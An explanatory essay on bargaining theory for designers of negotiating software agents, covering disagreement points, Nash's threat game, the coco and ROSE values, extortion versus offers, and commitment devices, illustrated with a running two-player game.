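In the 1989 experiment comparing the two rules, Binmore and colleagues found that the strategic prediction (deal me out), under which outside options do not matter unless a bargainer would otherwise go elsewhere, performed well against the conventional one (split the difference). The predictions differ most when the outside option is worth half the pie. With 10 units and an outside option of 5, Row gets 7.5 under split the difference and 5 under deal me out.

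Navarro and Veszteg dropped the alternating offers in a much later test, *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (2020). They had 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo run virtual chicken farms. In each round, two randomly matched participants had five minutes to divide 150 hens, and could chat and exchange proposals freely. The farms differed in how many eggs each hen laid, how heavily production was taxed and how many hens the owner would get without an agreement. Both participants could see these details and the earnings from any division. There were 12 versions of the problem.

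On average, the agreements were closest to the deal-me-out solution. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions did poorly, partly because people cared about equal monetary payoffs, which conflicts with scale invariance. Navarro and Veszteg see this as consistent with the 1989 experiment and its follow-up, *Do people exploit their bargaining power?* (Binmore, Morgan and colleagues, 1991), where the bargaining was much more structured.

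It is less clear that the reasoning about threats explains the result. Navarro and Veszteg's participants received their fallback payoffs if time ran out, so they did not have to walk away to collect them. Deal-me-out also picks the agreement closest to an equal split that leaves nobody below their fallback, so people who like equal splits but will not give up much to get them would produce similar data.

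The most common agreement was an equal division of earnings. In five of the 12 versions, an equal division gave one participant less than their fallback, yet a significant fraction of pairs still chose it. They rarely did so when that participant would have lost 62% or more of the fallback. In the rest of the five, the loss was at most 44%. The experiment therefore places the limit of people's generosity somewhere between 44% and 62%, though it was not designed to locate that limit.

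Anbarci and Feltovich found that participants responded partially to disagreement payoffs, which fits neither rule exactly. When neither person's disagreement payoff is more than half the money, deal me out predicts no response and split the difference predicts a full one. Theory gives little reason to expect deal me out in their experiment, because participants could not settle after the deadline.

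Deal me out has also done well in an experiment on agreements that no court enforces. Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2015), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, assumed that people want to keep their word but find temptation hard to resist. They made two versions of each rule for this setting, and one of the deal-me-out versions clearly fitted the results best.

All these rules assume that the players reach a deal whenever one would benefit both. Binmore, Proulx and colleagues (1998) studied an outside option game in which hard bargaining over the division can destroy the surplus, and their participants often failed to reach an efficient outcome. An agent that demands as much as its outside option might justify can lose the deal and get only its outside option.

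### What a designer has to specify

An agent needs more information than a single number labelled "BATNA", so its designer needs to specify its default strategy in two parts. A single number is also ambiguous in experiments that give language models different BATNAs.

During an impasse, a manufacturer's agent negotiating with a supplier might keep buying parts from that supplier day by day, buy them elsewhere or halt production. Each choice changes the manufacturer's payoff while it waits, and probably the supplier's too, because the supplier earns money from daily orders. The designer should determine how long the agent can sustain its choice, since an agent that will run out of money or parts after a week has a one-week deadline even if nobody set one.

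The other part covers when the agent leaves, what it does next and whether it can come back. The agent should leave only if the rival's contract is better than what it expects from continuing to negotiate. If it leaves whenever the supplier's latest offer is worse than the rival's contract, it can miss a better deal. For example, if the rival's contract is worth 3, the supplier has just offered 2, and further talks would probably bring 5, the agent should refuse the offer and keep negotiating.

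Talks can also end without either side choosing to leave, for example because a platform closes the session or an agent uses up its computing budget. If the manufacturer would then sign with the rival, the value of the rival's contract becomes the manufacturer's breakdown payoff. With 10 units at stake and no other losses from delay, a small risk of such a breakdown raises the manufacturer's predicted share from 5 to about 6.5, even though the contract is still worth only 3.

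## Choosing a default to hurt the other side

Column would never play Right for its own payoff, but it may want Right as its default because lowering Row's disagreement payoff can get Column a better deal. A threat default is a default that a player chooses for its effect on the bargain, not because it would want to carry it out.

### Nash's two-stage game

*Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) describes Nash's 1953 game, in which players choose their defaults, as having two stages. First, each player commits to a default without knowing the other's choice, and the two defaults produce a disagreement point. The players then receive the Nash bargaining solution for that point.

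The model includes an umpire who enforces threats as well as contracts. Kuhn and colleagues quote Nash's explanation that a player would generally not want to carry out its threat, so the threat means little unless something forces the player to.

If Row commits to Bottom and Column to Right, the disagreement point is (−3, 2). The Nash solution maximises (x + 3)(y − 2), where x is Row's payoff and y is Column's. This product is 15 at (2, 5) and 14 at (4, 4), and it reaches its maximum of 15.125 between them, at (2.5, 4.75). Treutlein gives this solution as (5.5, 2.75), which is the same deal expressed as gains over the disagreement point.

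Row's 2.5 is less than its equilibrium payoff of 3, so Row would be better off if the agents could make neither agreements nor threats.

To check that neither agent would choose another default, we can work out the deal that follows from each pair:

| Row's default | Column's default: Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | (4, 4) | (2, 5) | (2, 5) |
| Bottom | (5, 2) | (4, 4) | (2.5, 4.75) |

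Bottom is better for Row in every column. Against Bottom, Column gets 2 with Left, 4 with Middle and 4.75 with Right. Randomising doesn't help either agent. If Column mixes Middle and Right, for example, it gains nothing until the probability of Right exceeds 25%, because the Nash solution stays at the corner (4, 4). Above 25%, Column's payoff keeps rising with the probability of Right.

Past that corner, Column's payoff in the deal rises by a quarter of a unit for each unit Row's disagreement payoff falls, and falls by half a unit for each unit Column's own disagreement payoff falls. Playing Right is an effective threat because it hurts Row six times as much as it hurts Column.

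Nash showed that the threat stage always has an equilibrium in other two-player games too, and that all its equilibria give the same payoffs. Any pair of defaults leads to a Pareto optimal deal, so a change of default that helps one player in the final deal hurts the other. The players' interests in the threat stage are therefore strictly opposed, as in a zero-sum game.

### Nash's axioms about defaults

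Nash also derived the result from axioms. He kept versions of his 1950 axioms and added two about the defaults available to each player, which Treutlein restates:

- Losing some of its defaults never makes a player better off.
- For each player, there is a way to restrict both players to a single default each without making that player better off.

Once each player has only one default, the disagreement point is fixed and the 1950 theory applies. In the running game, restricting Column to Right cannot make Column better off. We can then restrict Row to a single default, also without making Column better off. Column gets at least 4.75 whether that default is Top or Bottom, so Column must get at least 4.75 in the full game. By the same argument, restricting Row to Bottom shows that Row must get at least 2.5, the lowest figure for Row in the table's bottom row. Since (2.5, 4.75) is Pareto optimal,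 neither agent can get more.

### Does the result depend on the model?

In Nash's model, each player makes one threat and a deal follows at once. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce study a longer process like Busch and Wen's, in which play continues until the players sign a contract. Many divisions of the surplus can be equilibria in such a process. Abreu and Pearce add a small chance that each player is a stubborn type that follows a fixed plan. As that chance approaches zero, a rational player can secure nearly the payoff it would get in Nash's threat game by imitating a type that always demands this payoff and carries out Nash's threat while it waits for a deal. In the running game, Column would play Right in every period and refuse anything below 4.75. They also argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in a repeated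 setting.

In *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, Bolt and Houba (1998) modelled the bargaining stage as alternating offers with a risk of breakdown, and their results differed from Nash's. They could recover his results only by adding assumptions, which they concluded were implicit in the standard analysis.

The size of the damage also depends on the bargaining solution. With the disagreement point at (−3, 2), both agents have an aspiration payoff of 5, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about (3.29, 4.36). Row gets less than the 4 it would get from equilibrium defaults, but more than its equilibrium payoff of 3. The equal-gains rule, in the version that maximises the smaller of the two gains, gives (2, 5).

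### Threats with side payments

Side payments make Column's threat more valuable. Under the side-payment formula, each agent gets 4, which is half of their largest total, plus half of the amount by which its disagreement payoff exceeds the other's. Their defaults therefore affect the agreement only through the difference between their disagreement payoffs. Row wants its own payoff minus Column's to be as high as possible, and Column wants it to be as low as possible:

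| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Bottom | 3 | 0 | −5 |

This is a zero-sum game. Row's best choice is always Bottom and Column's is always Right, so the value of the game is −5. Row therefore gets 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, and Column gets 4 + 2.5 = 6.5. To carry out the agreement, the agents play Top and Left for 4 each, and Row pays Column 2.5.

*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) calls this outcome the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. The name comes from splitting a two-player game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players get the average of their payoffs in each cell, and in the competitive part, each gets half of its lead over the other. If Row plays Bottom and Column plays Right, for example, the average is −0.5 and Row's half-lead is −2.5, which add up to Row's payoff of −3. A player's coco value is the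 highest average in any cell plus the value of the competitive part to that player.

Raiffa, Selten and others proposed other solutions for games with threats. When side payments are possible, these all give the same result as Nash's, because every major bargaining rule then divides the surplus equally.

When players bargain to the coco value, a player's best threat can be what it would do anyway. In an example from *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), two hot-dog vendors choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach, where they earn $300 and $100. They would earn $680 in total if the second vendor went to the airport. The beach is also each vendor's best threat, so the coco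 value divides the $280 surplus equally, for payoffs of $440 and $240.

### The case for the coco value

When the players have no private information, Kalai and Kalai derive the coco value from five axioms:

- Pareto efficiency: the players' values add up to the largest total they can reach.
- Shift invariance: adding a constant to a player's payoff in every cell adds the same constant to its value.
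- Payoff dominance: a player that is ahead in every cell gets at least as much as the other.
- Redundant strategies: removing a move that only duplicates a mixture of other moves changes nothing.
- Monotonicity in actions: a player never loses by having more moves.

Their proof is easy to follow in the running game. First give Row a new move that yields (1.5, 6.5) whatever Column does. The largest total is still 8, and Row cannot lose by having the move, so Column cannot gain. Next, take away all of Column's moves except Right. Column cannot gain from this either. In the game that remains, the possible payoffs are (−4, 2), (−3, 2) and (1.5, 6.5), so Column is at least 5 ahead in every cell. By payoff dominance and shift invariance, its value must be at least 5 more than Row's, and since the two values total 8, Column gets at least 6.5. Neither step could have raised Column's value, so it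 must also get at least 6.5 in the original game. The same argument with Row restricted to Bottom gives Row at least 1.5. (The axiom about redundant strategies matters when a player's best threat is a mixture of moves.)

Much of the argument here depends on monotonicity in actions. To defend it, Kalai and Kalai describe two neighbours who share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. Otherwise, both get 0. The coco value is (3, 3), so one neighbour waters and the other pays 2. Suppose one neighbour's sprinkler is broken. The other could still water and get 1 rather than 0, and the neighbour with the broken sprinkler would get 5. If an arbitrator accepted that outcome, each neighbour would have a reason to break their own sprinkler first. The coco value stays at (3, 3), so neither neighbour has that incentive.

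The coco value also depends on how much carrying out a threat would hurt the player who makes it. Suppose one player can either accept payoffs of (2, 2) or punish the other, whose payoff then falls to 0. If punishing doesn't lower the punisher's own payoff, the punisher's value rises to 3 and the other's falls to 1. If it lowers the punisher's payoff more than the other's, both values stay at 2.

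A common alternative sets each player's disagreement payoff to the amount that player can guarantee itself, which ignores what a player loses by hurting the other side. For Row and Column, these payoffs are −3 and 3, and an equal division of the surplus gives (1, 7). But Column has to play Middle to guarantee itself 3 and Right to hold Row to −3, so it can't do both at once. The coco value gives Column 6.5 because it compares the two players' payoffs cell by cell.

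A computer can also find the coco value quickly, at least when there is no private information. For games with private information, Kalai and Kalai add an axiom that a player never loses by knowing more. In one version of the vendor game, the second vendor learns whether it will be sunny at the beach. The total value rises by 20, but the second vendor's share rises by 30 and the first vendor's falls by 10, because knowing the weather also improves the second vendor's threat.

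Kalai and Kalai present the coco value mainly as a guide for arbitrators, not as a description of how people bargain. In one of their examples, a manufacturer negotiating with a distributor can sell to another buyer instead. Over a range of prices, the coco value gives the manufacturer another 50 cents for each extra dollar this buyer would pay. This is the split-the-difference rule, which predicted outcomes less accurately than the "deal me out" rule in experiments with outside options.

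They also concede that the coco value can seem unfair. If one neighbour owns the lawn and the other just enjoys looking at it, the second neighbour still has to pay 2 for the watering. The owner would have watered the lawn anyway, but gets the money by threatening to let it die.

### Inventing ways to do harm

Diffractor (2022) objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that the coco value encourages players to invent ever nastier ways to hurt each other, even though they don't intend to use them. If one player gains an action that it doesn't care about but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the first player can demand $500 for not using it.

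The running game has the same feature. Without Right, the coco value would be (4, 4), so Column would give up as much as 2.5 to acquire a move that neither agent expects it to use. If Column could make Right worse for Row by another 10 without lowering its own payoff, it would gain another 5. Row has the same incentive. If Row found a way to take 5 from Column whatever Column did, the payoffs would return to (4, 4), and both agents would have spent resources on ways to hurt each other without gaining anything.

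Diffractor traces the problem to monotonicity in actions and uses the game of Chicken to test it. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose each driver gets 3 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The coco value is (3, 3).

Now suppose Row's car never had a steering wheel, so Row can only go straight. Diffractor argues that any sensible opponent would swerve, which gives Row 5. If Row then gets a steering wheel, the opponent will demand that Row swerve some of the time, and Row's payoff will fall. The extra option has made Row worse off, so a solution that matches this intuition must violate the axiom.

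The coco value satisfies the axiom because it gives Row only 3 when Row cannot steer. Column's best threat is to go straight, because a crash would give both drivers the same payoff, while swerving would leave Column with 4 less than Row. Row therefore pays 2 to Column to swerve, even though Column would lose 11 by crashing instead.

The car without a steering wheel and the broken sprinkler both leave one player unable to do what the other wants. Kalai and Kalai don't want that player to benefit, because players would then disable themselves on purpose. Diffractor thinks the player should benefit if the restriction is an accident nobody could have prevented. Someone might reasonably pay off an opponent that can only do harm, yet refuse to pay one that has other options. In the proof for the running game, this means accepting that Column gets 6.5 when Right is its only move, but denying that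 it must get as much when it could also play Middle.

Both positions are reasonable, and a payoff table is not enough to choose between them, because it shows which moves a player has but not why others are missing. For software agents, the reason could be hard to establish, since a developer can remove an option before the negotiation and describe its absence as a technical limitation.

A commenter on Diffractor's post defends the reasoning behind the coco value. The commenter argues that an agent can adopt a policy of going straight if bargaining fails, and has good reason to do so if the policy gets it a better deal. On this view, a player that could have swerved but has committed not to is in much the same position as one that never could. Diffractor had already objected in the post that a player with a threat default will regret it if negotiations sometimes fail. Column does have cause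 for regret after a failure, because it gets 2 from Right when it could have had 3 from Middle. But Column gains 2.5 whenever the threat works, so the threat is worthwhile on average unless talks fail more than about 71% of the time, assuming the threat does not make failure more likely.

Someone who rejects the coco value because it rewards threats may have to give up more than monotonicity in actions, because other axioms also lead to it. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) defines a value that equals the coco value in two-player games. According to the abstract, one of its axioms is that all players get the same amount if no group has an "effective threat", meaning a way to guarantee that its total payoff exceeds everyone else's combined. Another is that the value of two unrelated games played together is the sum of their separate values. The others are counterparts of standard axioms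 for dividing gains within groups.

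## Defaults that leave threats out

Under the coco value, Row accepts (1.5, 6.5) because Column would otherwise play Right. That looks like extortion, but Row also gets 4.5 more from the deal than if the talks failed. Whether Column is threatening Row or offering it something depends on what would have happened if Column had made no proposal.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Most recent philosophical work on this question starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 article on coercion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of his conditions, one person coerces another out of an action if, to prevent it, the first credibly announces that the action will have unwelcome consequences, and the second refrains at least partly to avoid them.

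Ordinary offers have the same form as threats. A robber tells a passer-by to hand over her valuables or get hurt, and a salesman tells a customer to pay or go without a holiday. We can tell the two apart by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline. Getting hurt is worse than the baseline of an ordinary walk home, so the robber is making a threat. The salesman is making an offer, because a customer who doesn't pay would normally go without a holiday.

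Nozick considered two baselines, the course of events people would normally expect and the course morality requires. These usually agree, but Kiener's *Coercion* discusses Nozick's best-known example of a case where they don't. A slave owner who beats a slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because the owner should not be beating anyone or owning slaves. Nozick's rule was to use whichever course the recipient prefers, here the moral one, so the proposal counts as a threat.

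The baselines can also conflict in the other direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* mention a drug dealer who will stop supplying an addicted customer unless the customer assaults someone. This is a threat relative to the expected baseline, because the customer normally gets the drugs, but not relative to the moral baseline, because the dealer has no duty to sell them.

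Both baselines have problems. According to *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, Harry Frankfurt objected to the expected baseline because a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making them a poorer offer. The moral baseline requires agreement about what people owe one another. If nobody has a duty to rescue a drowning stranger, someone who demands a fortune for an easy rescue is not making a threat under that baseline.

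In *Extortion and trade negotiations* (2016), Stuart Armstrong puts the distinction in game-theoretic terms. One player can leave the default alone or make a threat, and the other can then surrender or resist. The threat is extortion if four things are true:

- Surrender is the best outcome for the player making the threat.
- Surrender is worse than the default for the victim.
- Carrying out the threat would leave the player who made it worse off than either backing down or the default.
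- Carrying out the threat would also leave the victim worse off than the default.

Threatening to walk away from a trade does not meet the last condition, because carrying out the threat only leaves the other side at the default.

If the default in the running game is (3, 3), Column's demand meets all four conditions. If Row surrenders, Column gets 6.5 and Row gets 1.5. If Column carries out the threat, Column gets 2 and Row gets −3. If the default is instead (−3, 2), the same agreement is a trade in which each agent gains 4.5.

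Armstrong argues that real disputes are hard to classify because the parties disagree about the default. Suppose managers want to cut pay. The union says the company has always paid decently, so the cut departs from the default. The managers reply that the default is for the company to make a profit, and that pay should fall because the industry is in decline. Using the expected baseline doesn't resolve the dispute, because each side can point to a different pattern in the company's past. Armstrong thinks having some known default matters more than having exactly the right one, since people can adjust to it.

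### Defaults that are best replies

Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* proposes a way to choose a disagreement point without relying on custom or morality. A player whose default is a threat will regret it whenever talks fail, so Diffractor concludes that a disagreement point should be taken seriously only if each player's default is its best reply to the other's. From such a point, the players maximise their total payoff and share the surplus equally.

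In the running game, only Bottom and Middle qualify as defaults. They produce (3, 3), and splitting the surplus of 2 equally gives (4, 4). Column can no longer gain by having Right available or by making it more harmful.

Diffractor's preferred version uses correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random device privately recommends a move to each player, and no player can gain by ignoring its recommendation while the others follow theirs. A traffic light does this for two drivers at a crossing. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent of each other.

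The game of Chicken shows the difference. As before, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and −10 if they crash, and if only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. A signal that randomly assigns one driver to go straight and the other to swerve gives each an average of 3. Neither gains by disobeying, because the driver assigned to swerve would crash by going straight. Without a signal, the only Nash equilibrium that treats the drivers alike has each going straight about 15% of the time. They then crash in about 2% of games and average 2.7 each.

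Diffractor also gives practical reasons for using correlated equilibria. Computers can find one in a reasonable time, while finding a Nash equilibrium is hard in general. Any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, which makes the set easier to handle mathematically. And agents that can carry out a joint plan when they agree can plausibly carry out one when they don't. That last assumption is stronger than it sounds, because the shared signal has to keep working after the talks collapse.

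However, a game can have many correlated equilibria, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them. In Chicken, the signal could always favour Row, which gives (5, 1), always favour Column, which gives (1, 5), or favour each some of the time. All of these total 6, the most the drivers can get between them, so there is no surplus to share and the choice of default determines the whole deal. A commenter on the post suggests that the agents could bargain over which default to use. That negotiation would need its own disagreement point, although the range of possible defaults might shrink with each round.

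The commenter who defended the coco value pointed out that an agent might adopt a harsh default as a policy and carry it out. But whether Right is a good policy for Column depends on Row's policy. If Row always gives in, Column does best with Right and gets 6.5. If Row rejects anything below 4, Column does best with Middle and gets 4. Both pairs of policies are stable, so choosing policies instead of moves does not favour Column's threat over Row's refusal.

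The same commenter points out that equilibrium defaults give agents a reason to change their preferences before they bargain. Suppose a printing firm can run its press by day or by night. Day printing is worth 10 to the firm and 8 to a neighbour who sleeps at night, while night printing is worth nothing to the neighbour. If night printing is worth 9.9 to the firm, its default is to print by day, and no agreement can improve on that. If night printing is worth 10.1, the firm's default is to print by night, and switching to day printing creates a surplus of 7.9. The neighbour then pays the firm to switch, and if they split the surplus equally, the firm ends up with 14.05 instead of 10.

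A change of 0.2 in what the firm gets from night printing therefore raises its payoff by about 4. A principal could exploit this by training its agent to slightly prefer whatever bothers the other side. The commenter does not think the objection is very strong, because agents may also gain by misrepresenting their preferences under the coco value. Still, the size of the jump is a particular weakness of equilibrium defaults. Under the coco value, the firm gets about 14 in both cases, but only because the coco value already compensates the firm for its threat to print at night.

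Ideally, the disagreement point would be whatever really happens when talks fail, but agents that always agree never find out what that is. Armstrong describes two people, one with food and the other with water, who will both die unless they trade. Neither would let that happen, so it is unclear whether death is a reasonable default. Diffractor calculates the default from the payoffs, which requires each agent to know what the other wants. The commenter instead suggests accepting that some negotiations will fail and using the results of those. This might suit software agents that keep records of thousands of negotiations, but failed negotiations probably involve unusually stubborn agents, whose behaviour may be a poor guide to everyone else's.

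### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed another solution, the ROSE value, which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". With two players and side payments, it works as follows:

1. Row moves first, and Column would normally reply with whatever is best for Column. Row pays Column just enough to choose the reply that maximises their total payoff instead. Row chooses the move that leaves it with the most after this payment.
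2. Column then proposes that they play the best plan available in the whole game. Row gets the amount from step 1, and Column keeps the rest.
3. The players repeat the calculation with Column moving first.
4. Each player's ROSE value is the average of its payoffs from the two orders.

Let M be the largest total payoff in the game, e_R the most that Row can extract by moving first, and e_C the most that Column can. Row's ROSE value is M/2 + (e_R − e_C)/2, and Column gets the rest of M. The coco value has the same form, but its competitive term measures how far one player can get ahead of the other. In the ROSE value, that term depends on how much a player can earn by paying the other to cooperate.

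For the running game, the calculation is:

| First move | Largest total | Other agent's best payoff | Amount extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Row plays Bottom | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Column plays Left | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Column plays Middle | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Column plays Right | −1 | −3 | 2 |

Both agents can extract 4, and randomising doesn't help either of them, so the ROSE value is (4, 4). Right is Column's worst opening, because Column can extract only 2 with it. If Column made Right worse for Row by another 10, the largest total and Row's best payoff would both fall by 10, so Column could still extract only 2 with it. Under the coco value, Column would gain 5 from the same change.

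Some games give a player a costless button that reduces another player's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever that player does. Diffractor proved that adding any number of these buttons to a game leaves its ROSE values unchanged, so nobody gains from having one. The ROSE value also gives every player at least what it could guarantee itself, and it changes only slightly when payoffs change slightly. For example, the printing firm gets 10 if night printing is worth 9.9 and 10.1 if it is worth 10.1. The firm could still gain by persuading its neighbour that night printing was worth 14, but a slight preference is no longer enough.

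Under the ROSE value, the neighbour who only looks at the lawn no longer has to pay its owner for watering it.

In Chicken, the ROSE value is (3, 3), so the players don't have to choose among equilibria. If Row's car never had a steering wheel, Row gets 5, as Diffractor thinks Row should. But the ROSE value fails Kalai and Kalai's test, in which two neighbours share a lawn. With two working sprinklers, each neighbour gets 3. If one neighbour breaks their own sprinkler, they get 5 and the other gets 1. The ROSE value thus removes the reward for finding new ways to harm others, but it also rewards players who disable themselves.

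Diffractor calls the solution resistant to threats and not immune to them, because a threat that applies only to some of the other player's moves can still pay. Suppose a haulier can take a free road, which is worth 10 to the haulier and nothing to the owner of a toll bridge, or cross the bridge, which is worth 2 to the haulier and 6 to the owner. At first, both solutions give the haulier 10. Then the owner finds a costless way to block the road, so that a haulier who takes it gets 0. The results are:

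| What the owner can do | Coco value (haulier, owner) | ROSE value (haulier, owner) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Block the road, leaving the haulier with 0 | (5, 5) | (7, 3) |
| Set a trap on the road, leaving the haulier with −100 | (3, 7) | (7, 3) |

The owner's ROSE value rises by 3, half of the 6 the owner could extract by moving first. A more destructive threat does not raise it further, because the haulier can always avoid the damage by using the bridge.

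A solution that ignored all conditional threats might also rule out ordinary prices. Suppose a baker can either give a loaf to a customer or throw it away, and gains nothing either way. The ROSE value gives him essentially nothing for the loaf. If the game also lets him hand it over only in return for a stated price, the ROSE value splits the loaf's value equally between him and the customer. But a price is itself a conditional threat to withhold the bread, so the baseline problem returns in the choice of which actions the game allows.

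The case for the ROSE value is also incomplete. Diffractor showed that it is the only solution that satisfies a short list of attractive properties when one player can only pay, but did not find an equally convincing argument for games in which both players can act.

Without side payments, there may be several ROSE solutions. In a simple bargaining problem, a solution requires both agents to give up the same amount relative to their aspiration payoffs, using the slope of the frontier to convert between their payoffs. If Row and Column start from a fixed disagreement point of (3, 3), three deals satisfy this condition: (4, 4), about (3.75, 4.13) and about (4.13, 3.75). The disagreement point affects these deals only by limiting how much each agent could demand before the other walked away. Making disagreement worse for both agents changes the deals only if it raises one of those limits.

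### Refusing to give in

Equilibrium defaults and the ROSE value are rules that both agents would have to accept, but an agent can refuse on its own to make deals under threat. Treutlein thinks it is reasonable to assume that rational agents will refuse to give in to coercion, and argues that they should not measure their gains from a disagreement point that the other side created with a threat.

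*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that would cost her $500 to press and destroy all of Bob's money. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob always pays, each threat earns Alice $1,000. If she knows that he never pays, and she would have to press the button when he refuses, each threat costs her $500, so she has no reason to make one. She would still lose money on average if he paid less than a third of the time.

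Bob's policy of refusing works only if Alice learns of it before she commits herself. If she has already bound herself to press the button, refusing costs Bob $10,000 instead of $1,000, and he can gain only a reputation that might deter other people.

Row faces the same trade-off when side payments are possible. Some opponents will give up on Right if they know that it won't work, while others have committed to Right before they learn anything about Row. Row's average payoff depends on its policy and on which kind of opponent it meets:

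| Row's policy towards the (1.5, 6.5) deal | Opponent that Row can deter | Opponent already committed to Right |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Never accept | 4 | −3 |
| Accept slightly less than 4/9 of the time | 4 | about −1 |

Never accepting is better than always accepting if fewer than about 36% of opponents are already committed. Accepting some of the time is better still, and it beats always accepting if fewer than half of opponents are committed. If Column's threat is accepted 4/9 of the time, it earns Column an average of 4, the same as not making one.

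Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a similar policy for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of some money and both get nothing if the other rejects it. If Bob thinks an equal split is fair and Alice demands 60%, Bob should accept with a probability just under 5/6. Alice then expects slightly less than 50% on average, so she gains nothing by demanding more than half, and most deals still go through.

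Policies like these have to be credible. When Row rejects 1.5 and gets −3, it does something it would rather not do, just as Column does when it plays Right. If Column expects Row to reconsider at the last moment, the policy will not deter it.

An agent that refuses threats also has to decide what counts as one. Armstrong's *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* distinguishes extortion from brinkmanship, where a player threatens only to make a deal fail. In the running game, Column might demand (3.5, 4.5) and say that it will otherwise play Middle. If Row refuses, it gets 3, only 0.5 less than if it accepts. If Row refuses the demand backed by the threat to play Right, it loses 4.5. A policy of rejecting every unequal demand would treat these cases alike, although the reasons for refusing and the resulting losses are quite different.

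The most serious danger is that each agent might see the other as the one making threats. Diffractor imagines a driver in Chicken who decides to go straight and expects the other driver to swerve, since that is the best reply. If the other driver promises to crash unless they take turns, the first driver dismisses this as a threat and keeps going. Two drivers who reason this way both get −10. Something similar could happen in the pay dispute if the union and the managers each told their agent never to yield to threats. The union's agent would treat the pay cut as a threat, the managers' agent would treat a strike as one, and neither could accept a compromise that both sides would prefer to a shutdown.

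## Why a default is believed, and what happens when agents deviate

Column's threat to play Right and Row's policy of rejecting unfair deals both work only if the other agent believes them. Once the talks have failed, Column gets 2 by carrying out the threat and 3 by playing Middle, so Row may expect Column to switch to Middle. If Row does, the disagreement point is in effect (3, 3) instead of (−3, 2), and Nash's rule gives (4, 4) instead of (2.5, 4.75).

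An agent can also break an agreement after the talks succeed. If the agents agree on Top and Left, Column can raise its payoff from 4 to 5 by playing Middle, which leaves Row with 2. Row can do the same to Column by playing Bottom.

Column gains 1 by breaking the agreement, and also gains 1 by not playing Right after talks fail. Row wants a court to enforce the agreement, but is unlikely to sue Column for failing to harm it. Since neither agent wants Column to play Right once talks have failed, a threat default needs something that makes Column do so anyway. The equilibrium defaults, Bottom and Middle, need no such support, because neither agent gains by deviating from them.

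### Contracts and programs

Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1950s that a player can gain by binding itself before a game starts, for example by handing its move to a representative with irreversible instructions. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) studies conditional commitments, which depend on the other player's commitment. A shop makes one when it promises to match any competitor's price. A legal contract is another example, because each signature binds only if the other party signs too.

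Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by letting a commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the action that results from it.

In one example, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each spouse can hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse can gain by switching to a tough lawyer or having no lawyer.

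Software agents can use their own code as a commitment. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise.

If its text matches the other agent's program, the program would play Top for Row and Left for Column. Otherwise, it would play Bottom for Row and Middle for Column. If both agents submit it, each gets 4. If Column submits anything else, Row's program plays Bottom and Column gets at most 3, so Column has no reason to deviate. The program prevents both kinds of deviation because neither agent can choose again once it is running.

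### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues prove a commitment folk theorem, named after a similar result for repeated games. For any finite two-player game, there is a single set of commitment devices whose equilibria produce every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least its min–max payoff. A player's min–max payoff is the lowest payoff its opponent can hold it to when the player responds as well as it can. In the running game, this is −3 for Row and 3 for Column.

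In the proof, each device specifies a joint plan and a fallback move. If both devices specify the same plan, they carry it out. Otherwise, each plays its fallback, which in equilibrium is the strategy that holds the other player to its min–max payoff. For Column, that strategy is Right, so if Row stays out, Column's device plays it and Row gets at most −3.

The theorem therefore allows a wide range of outcomes. On the upper edge of Row and Column's feasible set, every deal from (2, 5) to (4.5, 3) is possible. The outcome (−2, 3) is also possible, although Row's payoff is 5 lower than it would be without commitment devices and Column's is no higher. Commitment devices make good agreements possible, but they don't guarantee one or determine which agreement the players will reach.

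Kalai and colleagues call their devices voluntary because each player can still play the original game without committing, and the other player's device cannot then react to the particular move they make. That freedom may be worth little, since Row would get 3 without any devices but gets −3 if it alone does not commit.

Middle is a harsh enough fallback for Column to support (4, 4), because Row would get only 3 by staying out. Column needs to threaten the harsher Right only for deals that give Row less than 3, such as (2, 5) or Nash's (2.5, 4.75). A designer who wants agents to reach agreements that are better for both than equilibrium play could therefore restrict their fallbacks to equilibrium defaults.

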